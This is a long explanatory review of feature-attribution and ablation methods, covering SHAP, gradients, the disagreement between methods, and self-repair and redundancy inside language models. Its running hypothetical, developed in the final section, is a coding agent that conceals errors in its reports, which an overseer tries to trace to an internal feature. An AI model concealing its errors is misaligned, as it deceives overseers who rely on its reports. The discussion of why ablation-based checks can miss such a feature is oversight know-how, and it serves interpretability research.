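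Günther and colleagues obtain the same kind of result for methods for identifying what would change the output. A gradient is uninformative if the slope can change arbitrarily fast from one point to the next. For instance, the function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. The slope at a single point can therefore be steeply negative even though the function rises over any noticeable distance. Limiting how fast the slope can change makes the gradient informative. For polynomials, it is enough to limit the degree and the coefficients.

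Whether a counterfactual explanation is informative depends on how thorough the search is. If the altered input is known to be the nearest one with a different decision, then every closer input gets the original decision, which is information about a whole region. Practical search methods usually can't guarantee this, and without the guarantee the altered input is uninformative for deep trees and for continuous functions in general. Statements of sufficiency have a similar weakness. A rule that guarantees the prediction for every input it covers is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, but a rule that holds for 95% of those inputs is not.

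So the difference between the two kinds of explanation is smaller than the impossibility theorem alone suggests. A gradient establishes how the output responds to very small changes, and a counterfactual explanation establishes the output for the one altered input it presents. Neither supports conclusions about other inputs unless the user knows something more about the model, such as a proven limit on how fast the output or its slope can change. Users rarely have such a limit for large neural networks. Günther and colleagues think this limitation of the explanations matters less for exploring data or debugging code than in legal or safety-critical settings, where people expect to rely on the explanation.

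*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves another limit on both kinds of explanation. People often want scores to be robust, meaning that similar inputs get similar scores, and to indicate a helpful change whenever one is available. No method can do both for every continuous model. Suppose that applicants just below some value of a feature can succeed only by lowering it, and those just above only by raising it. The score must then be negative on one side and positive on the other. If it changes without a jump, it is zero somewhere in between, and an applicant there would wrongly conclude that changing the feature would not help. The paper gives counterexamples for SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations.

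### Corrected SHAP scores

Some of SHAP's failures arise specifically because it averages the model's output over inputs very different from the one being explained. Marques-Silva and colleagues show this with a model that has two features, each 0 or 1. The input to explain is x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

As long as x1 is 1, the output is 1 and x2 makes no difference. Changing x1 to 0 changes the output to 3/2. An explanation of the output should therefore mention x1 and leave out x2.

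SHAP gives the opposite result. The average output is 3/4 over all four rows, 1 over the rows where x1 is 1, and 5/4 over the rows where x2 is 1. Fixing x1 first raises the average by 1/4, and fixing it second lowers the average from 5/4 to 1, so x1's score is zero. Fixing x2 first raises the average by 1/2, and fixing it second has no effect, so x2's score is 1/4. All of this credit comes from rows where x1 is 0, but x1 is 1 in the case being explained.

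Another of their examples is a decision tree with four features, in which the first two together guarantee the prediction and changing either one can alter it. Both get a SHAP score of zero. The other two features are irrelevant to the prediction but get scores of −0.042 and −0.208. All four scores are exact Shapley values, so a more accurate calculation would not change them.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, keep the Shapley formula but replace the average output with a test based on sufficient reasons. In the simplest version, a set of features gets the value 1 if fixing them guarantees a similar prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature model, fixing x1 is enough and fixing x2 is not, so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues report that their definition avoids all the known unsatisfactory cases, and that their changes to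 existing SHAP software have a negligible effect on its performance.

The choice of test matters because, as Létoffé and colleagues note, one of the alternatives they define amounts to explaining a yes-or-no classifier in the old way, and it has the same problems.

The corrected scores don't meet the conditions of the impossibility theorem. For a model whose predictions are not all similar, they add up to 1 rather than to the difference between the output and the baseline output. They are not linear either, because you can't work out whether some features guarantee a combined model's prediction by adding up the results for its parts. If a feature has a corrected score of zero, changing that feature alone can't take the prediction outside the range that counts as similar.

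A positive score is much less useful for this purpose. The correction fixes the ranking of relevant and irrelevant features, but for the concealed error it leaves the scores at 1/2 for each reason in both the OR and the AND version, so the overseer still can't tell whether dropping the request for short reports would help. The overseer also can't tell from the score of 1 for x1 in the table above whether changing x1 would raise or lower the output.

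*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Dervovic and colleagues, 2021) changes the baseline instead. Its version of SHAP compares the input with counterfactual examples, which are altered inputs that get a different decision. The paper also introduces a measure of how well scores guide a person towards such a change, and its version did better on this measure than existing methods in tests with tree-based models on public datasets. These scores suit the user's purpose better, but the method must find some changes that work before it can compute them. Someone who only wants to know what to change could look at those changes directly.

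### Stating the task first

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to begin by stating their task, and do not recommend a better score. They argue that understanding a model is "not well defined without a concrete downstream task". For a loan, the task might be to find out whether an extra £5,000 of income would change the decision. The user can then add £5,000 to the applicant's income and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this brute-force approach can outperform SHAP and integrated gradients.

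Stating the task also shows when neither kind of explanation is suitable. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise, another records only the noise, and a model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second reading has no statistical relationship to the signal, but changing it would change the model's output. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, gradients, counterfactual explanations, SHAP and integrated gradients all assign importance to such variables. This describes the model correctly but would mislead someone trying to find out which measurements are related to the signal.

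A user may also want to know which features matter for a prediction problem in general, not just for one trained model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking from a single model can be faithful to that model, stay stable when the model is retrained, and rank every feature, all at the same time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the scores of at least 25 models and accepting ties between features that the data can't separate. The average doesn't help much in explaining what one particular model did.

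Running the model directly takes little computation if the user knows which inputs matter. Testing ten other values of one feature takes ten runs, or ten sets of runs for a language model whose answers vary. If the user doesn't know which inputs matter, they may have to test combinations, because the output may respond only when several inputs change together. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the number of runs can then grow exponentially with the number of features. Trying five values of each feature in every combination takes 125 runs for three features and almost ten million for ten.

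Few overseers can run a search of that size, so they have to decide which changes to try first. Contribution scores can suggest candidates, as can the model's own account of its reasons or an investigator's experience with similar models. A high score can be misleading, but rerunning the model with that feature changed will show whether the change has an effect. Using a low score to leave a feature out of the tests is riskier, because the overseer may never discover that the feature mattered.

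## How far the two families disagree on real models

An overseer who runs several attribution methods on one output may get a different list of possible causes from each. Researchers have measured how often this happens with trained networks, beginning with photographs.

### Gradients and relevance propagation on photographs

Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, compared gradient scores with relevance propagation on a picture of a scooter. The gradient scores were high on the empty street, while relevance propagation marked only parts of the scooter. Both maps make sense, as with the rooster behind the flowers. The gradient scores were high on the street because adding something like a motorbike there would raise the "scooter" score.

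The paper still calls relevance propagation the better method, partly because it won the 2015 test that replaced top-ranked patches with random colours. Samek and colleagues ran that test on three collections: ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and MIT Places and SUN397, which show scenes. They replaced 100 squares of 9 by 9 pixels in each image, or 15.7% of its area. A method's result is the average drop in the network's output over all the steps:

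average over k = 0 to 100 of f(image) − f(image with the top k squares replaced)

Relevance propagation had the largest drop on all three collections. On SUN397, the gradient ranking did worse than a random order. The network was trained on MIT Places, and the researchers suspect that its gradients are unreliable on SUN397 images because those images differ from the training data.

None of this makes the gradient map of the scooter wrong. Random colours can destroy a scooter but will almost never draw one, so a map earns no credit in this test for highlighting the empty street. The gradient scores also ignored the sign of each slope, so a square that could raise the output ranked as high as one that could lower it. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that gradient analysis "targets a slightly different problem". They defend the test as fair to all methods because it doesn't assume that relevance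 adds up to the output. But it favours methods that predict how much the output would fall if parts of the image were destroyed. On these networks, a contribution method predicted that better than gradients did.

### Six methods on the same predictions

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought scores from different methods were not directly comparable. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether their scores were positive or negative.

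The researchers turned these criteria into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires each feature to have the same position, sign agreement requires the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare how the two explanations order any chosen set of features.

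They applied six methods to models for tables, text and images. Two were gradient methods: the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input. The others were integrated gradients, gradient times input, LIME and a version of SHAP. One table described 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, and the models predicted whether the commercial tool COMPAS would rate a defendant as high-risk.

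On the COMPAS data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Any two methods from different pairs disagreed strongly on all six measures. Krishna and colleagues note this split but don't explain it. It matches the two families exactly, since the first pair measures counterfactual sensitivity and the second measures contribution.

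Poor approximation is an unlikely cause, because the same split appeared for a logistic regression. This model converts a weighted sum into a probability, so its slopes are easy to calculate exactly. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* shows with an even simpler model why the rankings can differ. Someone's capital in ten years is 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are investments of $100,000 and $1,000. The two rankings of these investments are opposite, and both are correct. An extra dollar adds more in the second investment, which has a slope of 10, but the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000.

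The results for text and images fit this explanation less well. For a network that sorted news sentences by topic, the plain gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top 11 words, although they belong to different families. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. On images, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, and other pairs of gradient-based methods, including pairs from the same family, also disagreed strongly. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on images, but they scored whole regions while the other methods scored single pixels.

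Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, people chose SHAP 66.7% of the time it was shown and gradient times input 7.0%. Their most common reasons were that a method had better theory or was more recent (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). One participant came close to asking what each method measures, seeing "no reason to believe the gradient holds anywhere other than very locally". Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb and 36% had no way to resolve them.

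*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that their explanations agree more. This gives users fewer conflicts to resolve, but it changes the model, and users still can't tell which explanation of the original model was right, or whether both were.

### Tests with a known answer

To check whether a method is wrong, researchers need a case where they know the right answer. Mamalakis and colleagues provide one with a network that compares the area covered by circular and square frames. If the squares cover more, each of their pixels should count in favour of the network's answer and each circle pixel against it, compared with a blank image. The network was more than 99% accurate, so the pixels' contributions to its answer should be close to this pattern.

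In the examples Mamalakis and colleagues examined, the correlation with the known contributions was 0.5 to 0.6 for integrated gradients, gradient times input and a version of SHAP. Relevance propagation reached 0.8 to 0.9 with a combination of rules, but only 0.1 to 0.2 with the rule that uses positive weights alone, because that rule gave circles and squares the same sign. These methods are all meant to estimate contributions, so the differences don't come from asking different questions. The researchers didn't judge the plain gradient by the same standard, since it measures something else.

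A trained network may not use the features its designers intended. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge. It classified every training image correctly but ignored the objects in the centre. They therefore built networks with weights set by hand. The main one counts the pixels of each colour in an image, excluding the background, and outputs the most common colour. Every coloured pixel matters equally, both in what adding or removing it would do and in what it contributed to the count.

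The background was a very dark grey. Integrated gradients, a contribution method, and occlusion, an ablation method, both failed the test when they used black as the neutral colour and passed when they used the true background colour. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

In these tests, the right answer is a set of contributions or is the same for both questions. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, instead worked out a separate right answer for each kind of method. They trained a network to make short-term forecasts of the Lorenz-63 system, a standard example of chaos in which three equations describe how the state (x, y and z) changes. They then calculated the correct slopes from the equations alone, and combined these with the state or a baseline to get reference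 values for the contribution methods.

The two kinds of score differ most clearly between the loops, where x and y are near zero. A tiny change there can send the system into the other loop, so the gradients for x and y are large. Gradient times input gives both variables low scores because it multiplies those large gradients by values close to zero.

Over 500 points, the correlation between the gradient and the methods related to gradient times input ranged from −0.08 to 0.02. The sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for their own kind of method, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference for the other kind. The one exception was again the relevance propagation rule that uses only positive contributions. Higgs and colleagues conclude that the method families answer different questions, and that there is no single true explanation for them all to approximate.

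They also found a mismatch that the methods didn't cause. The scores tended to be furthest from the physics inside the loops, where the network's forecasts were slightly better. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can have the wrong slopes and still forecast well. A gradient that disagrees with the physics may therefore accurately describe a network that has learned the wrong dynamics.

### Language models

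Recent comparisons on language models mostly check scores against an intervention. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two models descriptions of ethical conflicts, with or without a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. They trained a small extra network to edit the model's internal values at every token, so that its next-token probabilities came closer to those the other prompt would have produced. They then used integrated gradients to divide this improvement among the edits, and removed single edits to measure their effect.

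For each response they tested ten edits, the five with the largest scores and five chosen at random. The median rank correlation between score and effect was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Ranking the edits by size alone gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53. The scores were therefore a useful but far from perfect guide to which edits mattered. Choosing half of the edits for their large scores probably made the effects easier to rank.

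Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, studied models that answer questions from retrieved passages and cite them. A cited passage may agree with an answer that the model took from memory. To find such cases, they took a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, such as a year, changed it to a false one in the passages, and asked again. They labelled the original answer as coming from the passages if the model now gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original value. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could label came from memory.

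They then tested how well ten methods could separate the two groups without editing the passages, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667, depending on the model. The best approach compared the model's probabilities for the disputed token with and without all the passages, and averaged 0.79. Abbas and colleagues warn that even this signal reflects what the model had learned, which may differ from what it used. For example, a model that has already learned a date can still copy it from a passage.

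The labels have a similar weakness. For one model, the share of answers labelled as coming from memory rose from 4.6% when the false year was 2 to 5 years off to 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. The source of the original answers can't depend on which false year the researchers chose later. So the labels partly reflect how readily a model accepts an implausible date, and a method that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong.

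Other work compares methods by how useful they are for a task. *GrAInS* (2025) uses attribution scores to choose tokens for steering (adjusting a model's internal values to change its behaviour). Integrated gradients were more reliable for this than plain gradients or SmoothGrad. So a contribution method such as integrated gradients can be the better tool even when the aim is to change the output.

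### Why the scoring is hard to make neutral

Most comparisons still judge methods by removing features. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, compares its own method with five others on six language models. It scores the methods by how quickly the output changes when the top-ranked tokens are deleted, whether those tokens are necessary, and whether they are sufficient.

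If a test removes one feature at a time, ablation gets a perfect score by definition, because its scores are the results of that test. If the test is completeness, integrated gradients passes by definition and ablation usually fails. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* combines the two tests in a property called Sensitivity-n. A method has this property if, for every set of n features,

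sum of their scores = f(input) − f(input with those n features set to 0).

Ablation of single features satisfies this for n = 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero satisfies it when n is the total number of features, a property called completeness. One set of scores can't always satisfy both conditions. In the concealed-error example, removing both reasons changes the output by 1 in either version, but removing just one changes it by 0 in the OR version and by 1 in the AND version. No two scores can add up to 1 if each must be 0, as in the OR version, or if each must be 1, as in the AND version.

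The paper proves that none of the five methods it studied satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly on the task. In that case, all five give the same scores. On other models, each set of scores describes the model only partly, because one number per feature cannot show how features combine.

The researchers also measured how closely each method's scores matched the effect of removing features. For each value of n, they removed 100 random sets of n features and calculated the correlation between the summed scores and the change in output. Ablation was best for small sets and got worse as the sets grew, while integrated gradients was better at capturing the joint effect of many features. With a very shallow network that rated film reviews, all the methods agreed and had almost perfect correlations for nearly every n, as the theorem predicts for a model that is close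 to linear.

The same thing happened with a single image of a handwritten zero. When the researchers removed pixels in order of rank, the output changed faster at first with the ablation ranking, but after about 20 pixels integrated gradients was ahead. The winner therefore depends on whether the test stops at 10 pixels or continues to 100. The comparison did not include plain gradients, and Sensitivity-n would be a poor test of them because it always sets features to zero instead of changing them slightly.

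Removal can also produce inputs unlike any the network has processed before. Zhang and colleagues tested this by making their hand-built network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. They ranked attribution methods by how well they matched the known answer and by three common tests, then calculated the correlation between the rankings.

| Test | Predictable network | Network with unpredictable reactions |
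|---|---|---|
| Inserting top-ranked pixels | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deleting top-ranked pixels | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

When models reacted unpredictably, the insertion test gave almost no information about which methods were right. Trained networks often react oddly to unfamiliar inputs, so a win in a removal test is weaker evidence than it looks. This also applies to the 2015 result for relevance propagation, since squares of random colour are rare in training photographs.

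### Which disagreements are errors

Two methods contradict each other only if they are meant to measure the same quantity for the same features, with the same baseline or change. The gradient and contribution maps of the scooter don't meet this condition, and neither do the two rankings of the investments or the scores between the loops of the Lorenz system. In each case both answers can be correct, and averaging them or choosing one would lose information.

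Contributions measured from different baselines don't contradict each other either. Higgs and colleagues describe a network that estimates the global mean temperature from a temperature map. With a baseline of zero, contributions for 2022 were spread widely over the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850 to 1880 average as the baseline, they highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans, because they now explained what made 2022 warmer than that period.

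The wrong signs from DeepSHAP and the positive-weights rule are errors, since both methods are meant to show how much each pixel added to or subtracted from the output. The black baseline in AttributionLab is a different kind of mistake, because integrated gradients correctly explained the difference from a black image, but the user wanted the difference from the background.

Some of the measured disagreement could reflect either inaccurate methods or a real difference between the two kinds of explanation. Mamalakis and colleagues report that gradients in deep networks can vary almost at random from pixel to pixel. This may explain part of the near-zero correlation that Krishna and colleagues found on images, but their data don't show how much. In the language-model experiment by Im and colleagues, the correlations of 0.58 and 0.68 could fall short of 1 because integrated gradients was inaccurate,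 or because the edits interact, in which case an edit's contribution should differ from the effect of removing it alone. Removing edits in pairs would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the effect of removing two together differs from the sum of their separate effects, they interact.

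## Does removing one cause at a time miss what produced the output?

Researchers studying language model internals usually remove or replace one component at a time, because testing combinations takes many more runs. Mueller argues that this practice adopts the counterfactual theory of causation along with two of its known problems. It misses redundant causes and misleads investigators about chains of causes.

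Redundancy inside a network creates the same problem as the OR version of the concealed error. Suppose either of two neurons can raise a third neuron's activation to 0.95, and both together raise it to 0.99. Removing just one lowers the activation by only 0.04, so an investigator may discard both, although removing both would lower it by 0.99. Mueller expects this to be common in networks, where many neurons act at once and developers can often delete a large share of the parameters without much loss of performance.

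Dependence doesn't always carry along a chain of causes. In an example that Mueller credits to Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Hall counts this as one of the differences between dependence and production, which does carry along a chain.

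Mueller cites two conditions from Halpern that together guarantee that C depends on A when A acts through B. For each value of B, some value of A can bring it about, and every path from A to C runs through B. Single neurons rarely meet either condition, because many other neurons also influence B, and a layer of 1,000 neurons between A and C creates 1,000 paths between them. The whole residual stream might qualify as a bottleneck, but it is too coarse to interpret.

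### Number sequences in Pythia 70M

Mueller's case study shows what an investigator can miss by keeping only components that change the final output. Marks and colleagues had traced how Pythia 70M, a very small language model, continues a list numbered 1, 2, 3 with "4". They found one mechanism that copies earlier elements of the text and another that promotes the next item in a sequence. The second mechanism relied on a feature in layer 3 that had no incoming connections in their graph, so the graph didn't explain how the model recognised a sequence.

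Mueller applied the same method but measured effects on that feature instead of on the output. Features in layer 0 detected particular numbers and fed features in layer 1 that detected series of numbers in any order. Those fed features in layer 2 that detected increasing series. A parallel chain led from features that detected commas to features that detected comma-separated lists of numbers.

This is a single example, and Mueller labelled the features by hand. The new graph also included features for numbered citations, which may only reflect the texts used. The example doesn't establish that the early features behaved like the boulder, since they may have affected the output too weakly to pass the method's threshold. But it does show that local effects can explain a step that effects on the output do not.

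### Components that make up for a loss

The best-known evidence of redundancy comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how it continues sentences like one in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to someone. The next word should be "Mary". The model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of these sentences, and across all of them the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's.

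Three heads, the "name movers", attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Wang and colleagues ablated all three by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with unrelated names, which removed the name-specific information. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads now did the copying. They named the eight strongest of these heads "backup name movers". Only four of the eight had closely resembled name movers before the ablation.

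The researchers had found the name movers by changing only what each head sent directly to the output, without letting other heads respond. If they had only removed the heads and watched the output, they would have had little reason to think these heads mattered.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In one example, doing this to attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the model's original answer.

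### Direct and total effects

McGrath and colleagues measured this compensation by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is the change in the logit when the component's own output changes and all other components keep their values from the original run. It roughly equals the component's score in direct logit attribution, so it measures contribution. The total effect also includes how later components respond when they are rerun after the ablation, which makes it a measure of counterfactual sensitivity.

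For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later components. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. The direct effect and the compensation were most closely related at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variance.

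Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual attention heads on ordinary training text, including a million tokens for one model. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

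Many heads in later layers were partly repaired in this sense, across several model families. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the correct logit rose after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

One source of it is plain arithmetic. Before the last step, the model divides the residual stream by a scaling factor that depends on its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the original factor and S′ the factor after the ablation, then

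change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the direct effect.

If the original logit is 10, the rescaling ratio is 1.02 and the direct effect is 0.5, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this as a warning that ablations can put a model into states that no real input would produce.

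### Contributions that later components cancel

A small total effect can also mean that the component's contribution never reached the output. Rushing and Nanda describe an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the early component also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. By their formula this counts as self-repair of 0.7x, but no other component has replaced the early one's contribution.

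McGrath and colleagues use a simple model to compare complete cancellation with a perfect backup. The model's output is the sum of its two components, and the earlier component writes 2 in the original run.

| | Earlier component | Later component | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation, original run | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Cancellation, earlier component ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, original run | 2 | 0 | 2 |
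| Backup, earlier component ablated | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In both cases, the earlier component has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 0, so neither ablating it nor measuring its contribution distinguishes the two. An investigator can tell them apart by the later component's contribution in the original run, which is −2 under cancellation and 0 with a backup. Someone who relies only on ablation can therefore miss a component that produced the output because a backup replaced it, while someone who relies only on one component's contribution can credit it even though a later component cancelled its effect.

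Cancellation is common in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. Their similarity score is 1 for additions in the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the additions of neighbouring layers tended to point in opposing directions, with an average score of about −0.2. Doubling what one layer added made the next layer's addition oppose it more strongly.

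This opposition was selective. Of the directions a layer wrote most strongly in, the next layer removed some almost completely and reinforced others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate interpretations and the next one deletes those that don't fit the context. For example, for the last part of "1,808,202", a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They did not test this explanation. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

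In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that apparent self-repair is the release of an opposing influence that was already there. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal values to the values they had for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured the contributions of later parts of the network at each step.

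As the neurons' signal weakened, the contributions of later parts changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on only after a failure would stay flat at first and then rise. Of the 81 later parts that the neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these gave more support to the verdict as the signal weakened. Lines fitted to three of the steps also predicted steps left out of the fit fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task with a one-word answer, so their rule may not hold for longer outputs such as work reports.

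They also tested ten heads in GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit, and seven followed the same rule. This makes the backup heads less like Billy's rock, which does nothing if Suzy's arrives first. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the eight backup heads together already added 0.57 to the logit difference in the original run, and added 1.68 after the name movers were removed.

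### Several sufficient causes at once

Mueller saw backup heads as evidence of preemption but noted that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Causes in a network usually add up, so removing any one of them has some visible effect.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) have since reported OR-like connections in GPT-2 small. They searched for important connections by both noising and denoising, and classified a connection as part of an OR gate if only denoising found it. As expected, removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect on the output. The connections in OR gates came almost entirely from heads with the same function, whereas AND gates usually combined heads with different functions.

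These are probably cases of overdetermination, not preemption, because denoising restores the value a connection carried in the original run, and an idle backup would have carried nothing useful. But this classification is reliable only if the two searches return similar numbers of connections. GPT-2 small is also tiny by current standards, and whether the largest models contain many such gates is still unknown.

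Removing components together can do more or less damage than the sum of their separate effects. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers and eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as that sum. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which traces why models overstate their confidence, reports that removing ten components together had a much larger effect than removing any one, but a far smaller effect than the sum. One would expect this if some of the components work only in combination, because removing any one of those would already do most of the damage.

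So no fixed correction can turn single-component results into the effect of removing a group. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) trace the difficulty to what activation patching measures, a component's indirect effect, which includes interactions that depend on the states of other components. In GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit, they found that patching either missed components that matter only under certain conditions or inflated their scores.

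### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to remove several components at once, but the number of possible sets grows quickly with their size. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Wang and colleagues tested whether their explanation, a circuit of 26 heads, was complete. Ideally, they would have removed every subset of the circuit from both the circuit and the full model, and checked that the two still performed alike. But 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets, so they tested a sample. Removing random subsets, or groups of heads with the same function, produced only small differences between the circuit and the model. A greedy search then found subsets for which the difference was as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so random sampling alone would have made the circuit look more complete than it was.

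The search takes much less computation if the investigator already knows the main components. Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each remaining head, first with the main components present and then without them, and look for heads whose effect grows. For the 141 heads other than the name movers, this takes 284 evaluations. Given a random backup head and a random other head, the method ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

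They also prove that an idle backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same slope and the same single-ablation effect in the intact model, so no score based on these measurements can distinguish them. An idle backup's contribution is correctly zero, since it did not help produce the output, but a developer who wants to stop the behaviour still needs to find it.

When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method ranked backups higher only 40% of the time. In tests on several mechanisms, its scores correlated with independently measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also offers no starting point when several causes are active at once and removing any one of them alone doesn't change the output.

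Mueller therefore also recommends injecting a component's value where it is normally absent, as denoising does. Chen and colleagues combine this with ordinary removal, which adds a second set of interventions but avoids a search through all combinations. The circuits they found this way were more complete, and removing them damaged the model's performance more.

More varied data can separate components that look redundant only on a narrow task. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help a model predict the names of countries. Either may be enough on questions about countries, but questions on other subjects would show that they do different things. The main drawback is the work of preparing the data, and more varied data won't help if two components behave alike on every input.

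Mueller argues against accepting a few missed causes, because models may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, and the missed causes would then not be a random sample. *Representation in large language models* (2025), by contrast, treats overdetermination as a problem for only one technique. Investigators can rerun a model on the same input as often as they like. They can also use a probe, a small classifier that reads information from activations, to check whether an intervention has affected other relevant representations. A probe helps if they already know which representations to look for.

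Mueller concludes that counterfactual methods are still the most practical, because investigators can change any value in the network and observe the result. Salmon's account, in which causes transmit a conserved quantity, is an appealing alternative, but it is unclear what that quantity would be in a language model.

### Ablating a suspected "deception" component

Suppose an overseer finds a feature that is active whenever a coding agent conceals an error in a report. The overseer ablates the feature, has the agent write one of these reports fifty more times, and sees no change in how often the agent conceals the error. This is good evidence that removing the feature in this way won't fix the problem in this setting, but the feature may still have helped produce the original report.

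The feature may be irrelevant, perhaps representing the topic of errors without influencing what the model writes about them. But another component may already have been having the same effect, or a backup may have taken over after the ablation. A later component may also have cancelled the feature's contribution in the original run, so something else produced the concealment. Or the ablation may have left part of the signal in place. Ahmad and colleagues show that setting a neuron to zero or to its average changes the relevant signal by a different amount on each prompt.

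Some of these possibilities are easy to check. The overseer can hold later components at their original values and measure how the ablation changes the probability of the sentence that hid the error, using the exact text of the original report. If the probability now falls, later components were masking the feature's effect. Gong and colleagues used this kind of test on the backup heads. After removing the name movers, they held the backups at their original outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. A fall alone doesn't distinguish a backup from cancellation, so the overseer also needs to check whether later components were already opposing the feature in the original run.

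An overseer can test for a redundant cause by injecting the feature into runs in which the agent reports its errors. If concealment becomes more common, the feature can promote it, and the overseer should look for other components that do the same. If concealment does not change, the feature may still promote it, but only in combination with something those runs lack.

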